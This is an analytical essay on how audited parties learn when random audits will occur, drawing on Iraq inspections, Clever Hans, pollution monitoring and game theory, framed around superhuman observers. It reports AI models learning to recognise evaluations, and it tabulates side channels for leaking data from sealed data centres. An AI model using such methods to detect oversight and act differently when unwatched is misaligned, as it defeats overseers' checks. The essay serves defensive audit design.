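In the vibration sensor example, the observer can reach 60% only if it knows whether high readings go with site 3 or site 7. At first it may not know this, and then its guesses are no better than a coin toss.

After each completed audit, the observer knows which draw produced that week's traces, so it gains a labelled example. If the inspector works remotely and the company can't see which site's records it checked, a fine may supply the label later. If such an audit finds nothing, the observer gets no label unless the inspector announces the result.

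Suppose the inspector audits either site 3 or site 7 each week, and the observer adopts whichever meaning of "high" has fitted more of the past audits. After 5 audits, the observer guesses correctly 53.7% of the time on average. This rises to 56.9% after 25 audits and 59.6% after 101, which takes almost two years. With more audits, its accuracy approaches 60% but cannot exceed it.

McDonald and Bar Or recorded 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o and saw a similar improvement, with all three kinds of classifier scoring higher as they trained on more of the conversations. But McDonald and Bar Or could make new examples at any time by asking more questions, while a company has to wait for the inspector to carry out more audits.

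A superhuman observer may not need to wait long, because it might know from general experience how people prepare for a long drive, or it might build a copy of the inspector's office and rehearse each audit there. The same 60% limit would still apply.

AI models undergo something like repeated sanctions during training, when a score rewards some of their behaviour and discourages the rest. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its evaluation after training aimed only at improving its capabilities. Neither result shows exactly what the models learned from the scores, but both fit the idea that an audited party gets better at recognising audits with experience.

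Past audits help the observer interpret this week's traces, but they carry no information about this week's draw, because the inspector makes a fresh draw every Monday. Chatbot users are worse off because their interests last from one day to the next, and McDonald and Bar Or note that an eavesdropper can combine several conversations by the same person. The inspector can also make past audits less useful to the observer by changing its office, vehicles or routine.

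### Better sensors raise the limit

A superhuman observer can also collect more traces. It might design a quieter sensor, hide one closer to the inspector's office, or pay someone to report when the van leaves. The data-processing inequality limits only what the observer can learn from the traces it already has, so it doesn't prevent this.

Suppose the vibration sensor now gives a number that averages slightly higher after a 3 than after a 7, with normally distributed noise. The best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d/2σ), where d is the difference between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A success rate of 60% corresponds to a d of about half of σ. The table shows what happens if the observer reduces only the noise.

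| Noise compared with the original sensor | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 60% |
| One half | 69% |
| One quarter | 84% |
| One tenth | 99.4% |

A human with a sensor half as noisy can therefore outperform a superintelligence with the original sensor. Similarly, under the Shannon–Hartley formula, a communication channel's capacity rises as its noise falls.

Reducing the noise tenfold by averaging takes 100 independent readings, and the observer may not have time to collect them before the audit. Moving the sensor closer may be easier, because most traces weaken with distance. If the inspector prepares its audits in a building that the company owns, sensor placement will probably matter more than how cleverly the company interprets the readings.

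## What have human inspectors given away, and at what cost?

United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq planned surprise visits from offices and hotels that Iraqi agents could enter, and they travelled with Iraqi escorts. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA do the same for its nuclear programme. Inspectors from both bodies could visit any site in the country without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse them. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive inspection regime that any international body had run, and explains how Iraq learned the locations of some visits in advance.

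### Bugs and spies in Baghdad

A visit left traces long before the inspectors reached the site. Staff in New York planned each mission in detail. The team then trained in Bahrain, flew to an air base 70 km west of Baghdad and took a bus into the city, where it worked from the third floor of a former hotel. Its chief met Iraqi officials to explain the purpose of the mission. For a surprise visit, the team kept the target secret and took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts would not recognise the destination until the last moment.

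The early surprise visits revealed a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes. But after 1992, teams repeatedly found nothing at sites that national intelligence agencies had suspected. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi counterintelligence. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened in on UN radio. They also placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad organisation. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus. According to a magazine report that Tucker cites, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as one of his own agents.

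Iraq learned the targets of several surprise visits through such methods, and inspectors arrived to find the sites emptied. But an empty site doesn't prove a leak. Iraq told UNSCOM in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed some of its weapons the previous summer, according to *Deception Activities*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Some suspected sites may have been empty for months. Iraq could also predict some visits, because UNSCOM chose its targets from intelligence tips rather than at random. Iraq knew where it had hidden things and tried to work out how much the UN knew.

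The UN was slow to react. Many UNSCOM staff had military or intelligence backgrounds, but Tucker writes that secrecy was foreign to the UN's culture, which encouraged the open exchange of information. UNSCOM eventually set up secure areas in its Baghdad and New York offices and restricted circulation of its internal reports. Inspectors began using call signs on the radio so that Iraqi listeners would not know who was talking to whom. Tucker calls these steps modest and does not report whether fewer visits leaked afterwards.

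Superhuman intelligence would give an observer little advantage if a microphone picked up an inspector naming tomorrow's site, because anyone who speaks the language could understand it. Intelligence matters more when the observer has to infer the decision from what inspectors visibly do.

### Clues from visible behaviour

Inspectors needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire on the helicopters. Teams tried to hide which site they would inspect by declaring a large block of airspace. Tucker says that this still gave Iraq useful clues, especially if it was worried about a particular hidden facility inside the block.

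Suppose inspectors are equally likely to visit any of 100 sites, and a declared block covers ten of them. Each site in the block now has a 10% chance of a visit, up from 1%, and Iraq knows that no site outside it will be visited that day. If only one of the ten sites has anything to hide, Iraq can clear that site whenever a block covers it. This will be unnecessary nine times out of ten, but Iraq may not mind if the site is easy to clear. A larger block causes more false alarms without shortening the 15 hours.

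Iraq also studied the inspectors. Silverman (2002), in *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*, interviewed Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman from 1993 to 2000, and Richard Spertzel, its biological warfare specialist. By their account, Iraq compiled detailed profiles of inspectors and their expertise, and tracked their travel long before they arrived. Spertzel recalled an Iraqi official asking a new team member, who had moved from Salt Lake City to Minneapolis or the reverse days before her arrival, how far apart the two cities were. The interview appeared in a US State Department publication four months before the American-led invasion, so the outlet was not neutral, but the account fits Tucker's.

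With such profiles, Iraq could have used a team's make-up to help guess where the team was going. A team with three fermenter experts, for example, was probably not going to a missile depot.

The IAEA gave away two visits by arranging routine maintenance with the sites soon after a new UN mission began work in November 2002. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the agency had asked one site for help replacing an air sampler and told another that technicians would check its surveillance cameras. Both sites therefore knew that inspectors were coming, although a UN spokesman had just told reporters that inspectors arrived unannounced.

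None of these accounts shows how often Iraq worked out a target from inspectors' behaviour alone. Iraq had little need to do so because it had microphones in the hotel rooms. The Iraqi record is therefore weak evidence about inferring targets from behaviour, though it is strong evidence about eavesdropping.

### What Iraq did with the time

Warning time lasts until inspectors secure the evidence, so Iraq could also gain time by delaying them after they arrived. In March 1996, Iraqi officials kept a team out of a ministry building in Baghdad for 18 hours. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who came or went, but they could not see inside. Duelfer admitted that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed by then. When reporters asked about a burning incinerator in the building, Iraq's UN ambassador replied that every building has some kind of smoke coming out.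 An earlier standoff, at the Agriculture Ministry in July 1992, lasted 17 days.

People can burn papers in eighteen hours, but they can't disguise a factory. Iraq said its Al Hakam plant made a pesticide and animal feed, but UNSCOM noticed that the plant's drying equipment could produce particles too small to settle on crops and the right size for people to inhale deep into their lungs. Documents later confirmed that the plant was for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

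Acting on a warning can also expose what the observer is trying to hide. In June 1991, Iraq trucked several calutrons, giant magnets used to enrich uranium, away from an IAEA team. The inspectors glimpsed the convoy on the road, but Iraq kept them out of the barracks where it had gone until it had left again. American satellites then tracked the convoy to another base, which they couldn't have done if the magnets had stayed well hidden in one place. The inspectors reached the base just as the trucks were leaving and gave chase, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

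### A horse that read its questioners

The best evidence of inference from behaviour alone comes from a much older case. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed able to read, count and add. *Clever Hans* describes how Pfungst tested the horse in 1904 with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not. In the addition test, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum.

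| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 tests | 10% of 31 tests |

Hans was reading the questioners' posture. He began to tap when a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner relaxed and his head jerked up by a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. In tests with large blinders, Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, which confirmed that he relied on sight. He responded reliably from up to 3.5 m away, but never correctly from beyond 4.5 m.

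The questioners did not know they were giving signals, and several refused to believe it even after Pfungst explained. Pfungst himself made the same movements before he discovered them. People who watched him work with the horse without knowing what to look for never noticed the movements.

Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory and tapped while 25 people each concentrated on a number. He saw the involuntary movement in 23 of them, and it was rarely as large as a millimetre. In another experiment, 12 people thought of words such as "up" or "left", and he correctly guessed the word from their head and eye movements in 73% of 350 tests. When he told people about these movements, they found them very difficult to suppress, and some could hardly do so at all.

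Questioners could not stop cueing Hans through self-control, but they gave nothing away when neither they nor anyone else he could see knew the answer. In one series, Pfungst asked which days of the week various dates fell on, and Hans got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew the answers to those four. When Pfungst moved on to more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out, Hans failed. An inspector could use this defence, now called blinding, by not telling the driver which site the draw had picked until they set out.

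Hans had another advantage over a passive sensor, because his own taps prompted the reaction he was waiting for. A company manager could try the same by reading the list of ten sites to an inspector on Monday afternoon and watching for a change in the inspector's reaction at site 3.

### What a published timetable costs

Air pollution monitoring in the United States comes closer than Iraq or Clever Hans to providing a measure of how much cheating a leak allows, because the regulator announces its monitoring days a year ahead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from local monitors to decide whether each county meets the limits on particle pollution. Many of these monitors sample only every sixth day to save money.

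Satellites can measure pollution on the other five days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. The air contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. An average taken only from monitored days would therefore be about 1.3% too low.

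The timetable is the most plausible cause. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around monitors that follow the six-day calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor was retired from the EPA's network, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap was widest where a bad reading would do the most harm. It exceeded 7% after months in which a county's pollution had been above the annual limit, and vanished when pollution was far below it. Local governments may have helped coordinate the response. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy.

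Zou's study shows that the monitors achieved little on the days when everyone knew they were off. After a monitor's retirement, pollution rose on what had been monitored days and hardly changed on the others. The study doesn't compare this timetable with a random one of the same frequency, under which polluters would have faced a one-in-six chance of a reading every day. Whether that would have deterred them depends on the deterrence threshold.

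The 1.6% gap appeared even though the polluters themselves don't face the penalty. The EPA penalises counties, and a county has to persuade many factories and drivers to cut back on the right day. A single company that owns all ten sites could coordinate its response much more easily.

More frequent monitoring reduced the problem even though the dates remained public. At sites with a reading every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because cutting back one day in three is harder to sustain. Daily monitoring leaves no unmonitored days, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

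The audited party may also control the instruments. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspiciously timed shutdowns and found signs of strategic shutdowns among clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Surprise visits to fish markets

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile that compared predictable and unpredictable visits. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. Vendors travel in groups between outdoor markets, which are in different neighbourhoods on different days. The researchers worked with the national fisheries service to assign 106 of these groups to three arms. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at nine in the morning, and 44 on days that the researchers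 varied at random. The rest received no visits under the programme. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent trained shoppers posing as ordinary customers to try to buy hake. Predictable visits reduced the chance of finding hake at a stall by 6 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections, a drop that could easily be chance. Unpredictable visits reduced it by 19 points. A difference this large between the two schedules would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

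Vendors avoided the predictable visits by selling elsewhere. The same vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays that the inspectors had not visited. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fisheries service did not randomly choose which market in each group's rotation to inspect.

Vendors learned how inspectors searched even though the visits were unpredictable. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors often accepted this excuse. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7, although that difference may be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute it to vendors learning faster when they were visited more often.

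In one case in their model, predictable visits also work better in the long run. An inspector with too few visits to deter cheating in every market should concentrate on some of them. The same reasoning applies to the company with ten sites, where a weekly audit chance of one in ten is enough to deter cheating. An inspector that can manage only one audit every two weeks gives each site a weekly chance of one in twenty, which deters cheating nowhere. If it announces that it will audit only five of the sites, each of those has a chance of one in ten and the company complies there, but the company can cheat freely at the other five.

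### Could these inspectors have kept their secrets?

UNSCOM's experience in Iraq offers some support for the view that leakage is unavoidable. Its staff included people with intelligence training, but information still leaked through microphones, telephone taps and a planted interpreter. Duelfer spoke of a mismatch between inspectors and the tools that a state can use against them. A superhuman observer could have all of those tools and would extract more from what they recorded. Pfungst's subjects also support this view, since they could hardly hold back a signal even when they knew what it was.

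But most of these leaks had avoidable causes. UNSCOM chose its targets well before a visit and worked in rooms that Iraq could bug. If a team had chosen among several suspect sites only after setting out, microphones in those rooms would not have picked up the target. Inspectors gave the 15 hours' notice because they were flying through airspace that Iraq defended. The EPA published its calendar because a random schedule would have cost more to administer. Clever Hans's questioners could have asked their questions without knowing the answers.

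There is therefore a strong case that better habits would reduce leaks through eavesdropping, airspace and timetables, even if some of the remedies are expensive. The case is weaker for involuntary signals. People who don't know the target can't reveal it this way, but somebody has to know it before the audit can begin. Neither UNSCOM's record nor the field studies provide a test of how much a trained inspector gives away to an observer who can only watch.

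Iraq's advance knowledge also failed to save its biological weapons programme. Iraq could empty a building before the inspectors arrived, but its foreign suppliers still knew what they had sold. UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq claimed the other 17 had gone to four regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. They would normally have bought it in packets of up to 1 kg, because it spoils quickly once open, whereas Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, as FAS records.

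## How much leakage can random auditing survive?

Random auditing can still deter the company despite some leakage if the inspector audits more often than the deterrence threshold requires. Bayes' rule gives the margin needed to keep the company's estimate of the audit probability from falling below the threshold, even after the company sees the trace that most strongly suggests no audit.

### The odds after a reassuring trace

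Suppose the inspector now makes a separate draw for each site every week and audits the site with probability p. The odds of an audit at site 7 are then p/(1 − p). If the company picks up a trace that is L times more probable without an audit than with one, Bayes' rule divides those odds by L, the trace's likelihood ratio in favour of "no audit". Cheating doesn't pay as long as the remaining odds are at least g/F, the gain from an undetected violation divided by the loss from a detected one. Deterrence therefore holds if

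p/(1 − p) ≥ L × g/F

for the largest L that any trace can have. With g = 1 and F = 9, the threshold is one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. An inspector that audits at exactly this rate can't afford any trace with L above 1, so it has no room for leakage at all. At a rate of 20%, it can afford an L of up to 2.25.

The simplest signal has two readings, "audit" and "no audit", and is right with probability a in either case, so its L is a/(1 − a). The table shows the audit rate each site then needs for the original penalty of 9 and for a penalty of 99.

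| Accuracy of the signal (a) | L | Audit rate needed, penalty 9 | Audit rate needed, penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 92% | 50% |

To withstand a signal as weak as the 60% vibration sensor, an inspector covering ten sites only has to go from ten audits every ten weeks to about fourteen. With a 99% signal, it has to visit more than 90% of the sites every week, which leaves little reason to choose them at random.

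L has to cover everything the company observes. If three independent signals, each right 60% of the time, all indicate "no audit", their likelihood ratios multiply to 3.4 and the inspector needs an audit rate of 27%. If ten such signals all indicate "no audit", it needs a rate of 87%.

### Limits on audit rates and penalties

The inspector's budget limits the audit rate. Raising the penalty F seems cheaper than auditing more often, because doubling F lets the inspector tolerate an L twice as large at the same audit rate. But penalties have at least three limits.

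The first is what the audited party can pay. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) covers computer networks whose members post collateral, which they lose if an audit catches them cheating. If collateral is the deterrent, halving the audit frequency doubles the amount each member must post. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models people who game a scoring system, also assumes a cap on the severity of penalties.

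False positives are another limit because they create the "over-penalization trap" described in the same paper. Suppose an audit wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time. With a penalty of 99 and a 50% audit rate, a company that never cheats loses about 0.5 per site per week on average, half of what it could gain by cheating undetected.

Finally, a higher penalty may not help an inspector that can't commit to an audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the "paradox of penalties", an old result about inspection games. Without commitment, the company cheats just often enough to make auditing worthwhile, and that frequency depends on the inspector's costs and benefits. A larger penalty doesn't change how often the company cheats and only lets the inspector audit less. The inspector also audits at exactly the rate that makes the company indifferent between cheating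 and complying, which leaves no margin for leakage. To keep a margin, the inspector has to commit to auditing more often than seems necessary at the time.

### Rare traces that give everything away

Even a rare trace can ruin deterrence. Suppose the inspector now draws daily and audits each site on 20% of days. On 1% of the days without an audit at site 3, the only instrument that works on site 3's machines is away for repair, and the company hears about it from the repair firm. The company learns nothing on all other days.

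The company hears this news on 0.8% of days, about three a year, and can cheat at site 3 on those days with no risk. On average, the news provides only about 0.003 bits of information per day about whether there will be an audit. At the same audit rate, the 60% vibration sensor provides seven times as much, about 0.019 bits. But the sensor never makes cheating profitable, because the chance of an audit is still 14% after a reassuring reading.

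How much three days a year matter depends on the violation. If the harm builds up day by day, as with pollution, the inspector has still prevented 99% of it. But a patient company that only needs to cheat once, for example to ship out a banned machine, will wait for one of those days.

Researchers who study leakage have run into the same problem with averages. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that a side channel can leak more than its Shannon capacity, the usual limit on how much information a channel can reliably carry. It proposes a stricter measure, maximal leakage, based on how much a signal multiplies an observer's chance of correctly guessing a fact about the secret, for whichever fact the signal helps with most. But this measure still averages over signals, and the news about the instrument scores only 0.014 bits.

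*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) therefore scores each outcome separately. The news from the repair firm scores 0.32 bits, because it raises the probability of "no audit" from 80% to 100%. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) points out that such scores depend on the prior probabilities, which here means the audit rate. At a rate of 20%, deterrence is safe if no trace scores above 0.17 bits.

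Local differential privacy is an even stricter standard, which caps the likelihood ratio of every outcome. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* notes that some researchers find it too pessimistic, but the inspector needs a cap of this kind. The cap only has to limit how strongly a trace can suggest that there will be no audit, because a trace that strongly suggests an audit doesn't tempt the company to start cheating, although it may give the company time to hide an earlier violation.

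Many physical traces have no such cap. When the 60% vibration sensor has normally distributed noise, a lower reading is always stronger evidence that no audit is coming, and there is no lowest possible reading. At a 20% audit rate, the company gets a reading low enough to make cheating profitable on 9% of the days without an audit. At 30%, this falls to 0.8%, and at 50% it happens less than once in two centuries. An inspector can therefore make dangerous traces extremely rare by auditing more often, but can't rule them out.

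### An opponent who can ask questions

A superhuman observer might be able to choose what it learns about an inspector's audit decisions. *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, by Alon, Emek and colleagues, studies an opponent who can learn the answers to b yes-or-no questions about a random choice the other player has already made. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each round ends in success or failure.

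In the Strong Model, the first player announces the odds, and the opponent then chooses the questions. This fits an inspector that publishes its audit rate before a company decides where to put its sensors.

Suppose the inspector audits a fixed number of the ten sites each week, chosen at random, and the company cheats at one site every week. With one yes-or-no question, the company can pick two sites, say 3 and 7, and ask whether the inspector is skipping site 3. It cheats at site 3 if the answer is yes and at site 7 if the answer is no, so the inspector catches it only by auditing both. With b questions, the company can pick 2^b sites and find one that the inspector is skipping, unless the inspector is auditing all of them. The table shows the chance that the inspector audits the site where the company cheats.

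| Sites audited each week | No questions | One question | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Alon and colleagues proved that all games of this kind follow a similar pattern. If the first player succeeds with probability q when nothing leaks, then b answers reduce this to at most q^(2^b), so each extra answer squares the limit. If the first player fails with only a small probability ε when nothing leaks, it can still guarantee success with probability 1 − 2^b ε after b answers. This protection lasts until b is about log₂(1/ε), after which the probability of success falls rapidly.

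The table understates the danger to an inspector, because the company doesn't have to cheat every week. It can ask whether the inspector is skipping site 3 and stay honest until the answer is yes. One reliable answer a week is then enough to defeat any audit rate below 100%, just as the news from the repair firm did. But the answers in the model are always correct, whereas most physical traces are noisy, so the model describes a company with a microphone in the planning meeting better than one with a vibration sensor outside.

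The inspector does better if it knows in advance what the company can find out. In the Weak Model, the opponent must choose its questions first, and the first player sets the odds with those questions in mind. Suppose the inspector audits five of ten sites each week and knows that the company can learn only whether site 3 is one of them. The inspector can audit site 3 every week and choose the other four sites at random. The answer is then always yes, and a company that cheats at any other site has a 44% chance of being audited there. If the inspector had chosen all five sites at random, a company that used the answer to decide where to cheat would have only a 22% chance of being audited there. In some large games, knowing the questions protects the first player almost completely until the number of answers, b, reaches about log₂ log₂ m, where m is the number of plans it chooses between.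 Slightly more answers reduce its success to zero. This limit grows so slowly that it is only about four answers for a million plans.

Alon and colleagues also show that the best strategy without leakage can be a terrible one with it. In one of their games, the first player succeeds half the time by choosing at random between two plans, but never succeeds if one answer leaks, because the opponent can identify the plan from it. Choosing at random among seven other plans succeeds three times in seven without leakage and at least once in seven when one answer leaks. An inspector that chooses at random between two efficient routes has the same weakness as the two-plan strategy.

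### Guards whose positions leak

Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in airports' methods for scheduling guards. The model behind their four-target example has n targets and k guards, and the attacker can learn whether a target is guarded for at most one target at a time. In one version, each target has a known probability of leaking this information. In the other, the attacker chooses which target to watch and has some probability of learning whether it is guarded.

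Without leakage, the defender only has to choose how often to guard each target, which a computer can work out quickly. When information leaks, the defender must also choose how often to guard each pair of targets at the same time, because seeing a guard at one target is evidence about the others. Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in finding the best plan is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes manageable if only a few targets can leak.

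One study tested five scheduling methods on checkpoint data from Los Angeles International Airport and on simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A leak from one target sharply reduced the defender's payoff, especially when the attacker could choose the target. The best possible plan lost about half as much as the traditional method in the simulated games and 65% as much on the airport data. When only five of the targets could leak, a defender using the best possible plan did almost as well as one with no leak.

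The traditional method is vulnerable because it uses very few combinations of guarded targets, at most one more than the number of targets. Xu and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the order of the targets before each draw, which allows a huge number of combinations without changing how often each target has a guard. When any target could leak, shuffling did almost as well as the best plan and ran in seconds instead of about three minutes.

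The same advice applies to an inspector that visits several sites a week. If it always visits sites 3 and 4 on the same trip because they are close together, a company that sees the van at site 3 knows to tidy up at site 4. Drawing each site independently removes this clue but makes drives longer and the workload uneven. It doesn't help if the decision about site 4 itself leaks.

### Revealing part of the decision on purpose

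An inspector with too few audits to deter cheating everywhere can gain by revealing something about where it will audit, as in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model of fish markets. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 people, 50 of whom will commit a crime unless they are certain that the police will catch them. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, 50 people commit a crime. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, and half of the people have brown eyes, only 25 do.

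Belgian police used a partial announcement of this kind against speeding. They named a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic, the exact location of the radar or how long it would operate.

Announcements work only if offenders can't move to where there are no checks. A company with ten sites can move its cheating from one site to another, as the Chilean fish vendors did, whereas people can't change their eye colour. In the model in *Timing of Inspections Predictable*, the value of predictability depends on the kind of work being monitored: periodic inspections are best when effort mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones are best when it mainly delays breakdowns. Preventing violations seems closer to delaying breakdowns.

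*Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, by Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, considers a defender who reveals information after the random draw. In its example, 9 air marshals protect 20 identical flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of having a marshal. An attacker gains 1 on an unprotected flight and loses 1 on a protected one, so attacking yields 0.1 on average and the attacker goes ahead. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight is unprotected and gains 1 if it is protected, for an average of −0.65.

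Now the captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and also on 82% of the flights that don't. An attacker who hears the announcement thinks a marshal is as likely as not, and has nothing to gain by attacking. (Xu and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker gives up.) On the 10% of flights without an announcement, the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The defender's average improves to −0.2, while the attacker's stays at 0.1.

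They also work out exactly when such signals help. Let U be the average value of an attack to the attacker, let A be the attacker's payoff and D the defender's, and let the subscripts c and u stand for covered and uncovered targets. The defender gains from signalling if and only if

U × (D_c A_u − A_c D_u) < 0.

If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the expression in brackets is zero and signals never help. An inspector that wants to prevent violations, and doesn't care about collecting fines, benefits whenever its audit rate is below the deterrence threshold. Above the threshold, its signals have nothing to add. (The condition also covers the opposite case, in which a defender that mainly wants to catch attackers uses signals to lure them in.)

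Warnings deter cheating only if the inspector sticks to its announced rule and the company can't independently check whether an audit is coming. Leakage undermines the second condition. Suppose the inspector can audit each site in only 5% of weeks, and the company complies only if the chance of an audit is at least 10%. The inspector could warn every site it is about to audit, plus enough others that one warned site in ten is audited. Half of the sites would then get a warning each week and comply. But if the company has a vibration sensor that is right 60% of the time, a reassuring reading at a warned site lowers the chance of an audit to 7%, and the company cheats. To allow for the sensor, the inspector would have to warn only about 35% of the sites.

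*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies signalling to hospital staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. When someone opens a record that looks suspicious, the system may warn that the access could lead to an investigation, and the person can go ahead or quit. The hospital chooses which accesses to audit only later. In the model, warnings never leave the hospital worse off, and in tests based on 10 million real accesses they gave better results than methods without warnings. However, they also scare off some staff with legitimate reasons.

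Yan and colleagues argue that a snooper who keeps trying until no warning appears will fail, because each attempt leaves a record and repeatedly quitting after a warning attracts attention. But a company can watch the inspector's van from a window and wait for a day when an audit seems unlikely, without leaving such a record. A snooper could also wait until the end of the audit period, when the hospital has spent its audit budget, so Yan and colleagues change their method to hold some of the budget back.

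### What a lack of audits reveals

The p in the odds calculation is the company's estimate of the audit rate before it sees this week's traces, and it may be lower than the inspector's true rate. In von Stengel's model, the audited party knows how many inspections there will be and counts them, but a real company may have to infer from past weeks whether the inspector can carry out the audits it promises.

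Lukyanov (2026) models this kind of learning in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*. The inspector is either functioning, which means it can audit more often by trying harder, or constrained, which means it is stuck at a low rate. The firm doesn't know which type it faces, but it sees whether an audit takes place each period. Each period without an audit makes a constrained inspector seem more likely. After enough such periods the firm breaks the rules, even though a functioning inspector would be trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

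One of Lukyanov's examples shows how quickly beliefs can change. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one up to 80%, and the firm at first thinks the two are equally likely. If a functioning inspector always audits at its maximum rate, the firm expects an audit with 41% probability. One period without an audit reduces this to 15%, already below the 22% threshold for a firm that considers only the current period. A second period without an audit reduces it to 5%.

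A firm that values its future needs more evidence that it won't be caught, because in this model a detected violation ends the relationship and all later profits. Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence leads to the trap however much the firm cares about the future. In the example, 61 missed audits guarantee this for an impatient firm and 9,892 for a very patient one. These figures hold for every way the two sides might rationally behave, and Lukyanov warns that they don't predict when a firm would start to violate.

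An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect. After two silent periods, a single clean audit raises the expected audit rate from 5% to 51%, if a functioning inspector still tries its hardest. This works only if the firm knows the audit took place. An inspector that checks records remotely and reports only violations may look inactive to the firm even when it is meeting its targets.

Lukyanov also finds that inspectors benefit from a higher minimum capacity, even if it lowers their maximum. Suppose a constrained inspector audits 10% of the time instead of 2%, and a functioning one at most 72% instead of 80%. The firm still puts the initial chance of an audit at 41%, but after one period without an audit its estimate falls only to 25%, which is above the threshold.

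## Can isolation keep the decision hidden until the audit begins?

An inspector that can't run more audits or impose larger penalties can try to leak less about its decisions. One way is to keep each decision in a room that lets almost no information out, and engineers already know how to build most of such a room. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Naci Cankaya's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers the ways information could leave a data centre and estimates the cost of blocking them.

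The survey describes a hypothetical international agreement on AI under which inspectors tap the cables that carry data in and out of a data centre, to check that its owner isn't training or running undeclared models. The owner might try to smuggle data past the taps, perhaps with transmitters hidden inside the servers. An inspector with an audit decision has the opposite problem, because it must keep its own secret from a company listening outside. But the walls that block the owner's hidden transmitters could also stop the inspector's decision from leaking out.

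### Routes out of a sealed room

Cankaya lists seven routes, one of which is a person with a flash drive. The table gives data rates for the other six, mostly from published experiments.

| Route | Bits per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 100,000 | Through 15 cm of concrete, using ordinary memory chips |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 | Over 6 m |
| Ultrasound in metal | 17 million | Through 6 cm of steel |
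| Ultrasound in cooling water | 4 million | Through layers of steel and water |
| Power cables | 1,000 | Software alone, by varying a processor's power use |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | Estimate only |

With hidden hardware, a power cable could carry millions of bits per second. So could an optical fibre, which is thin enough to hide inside almost any solid object.

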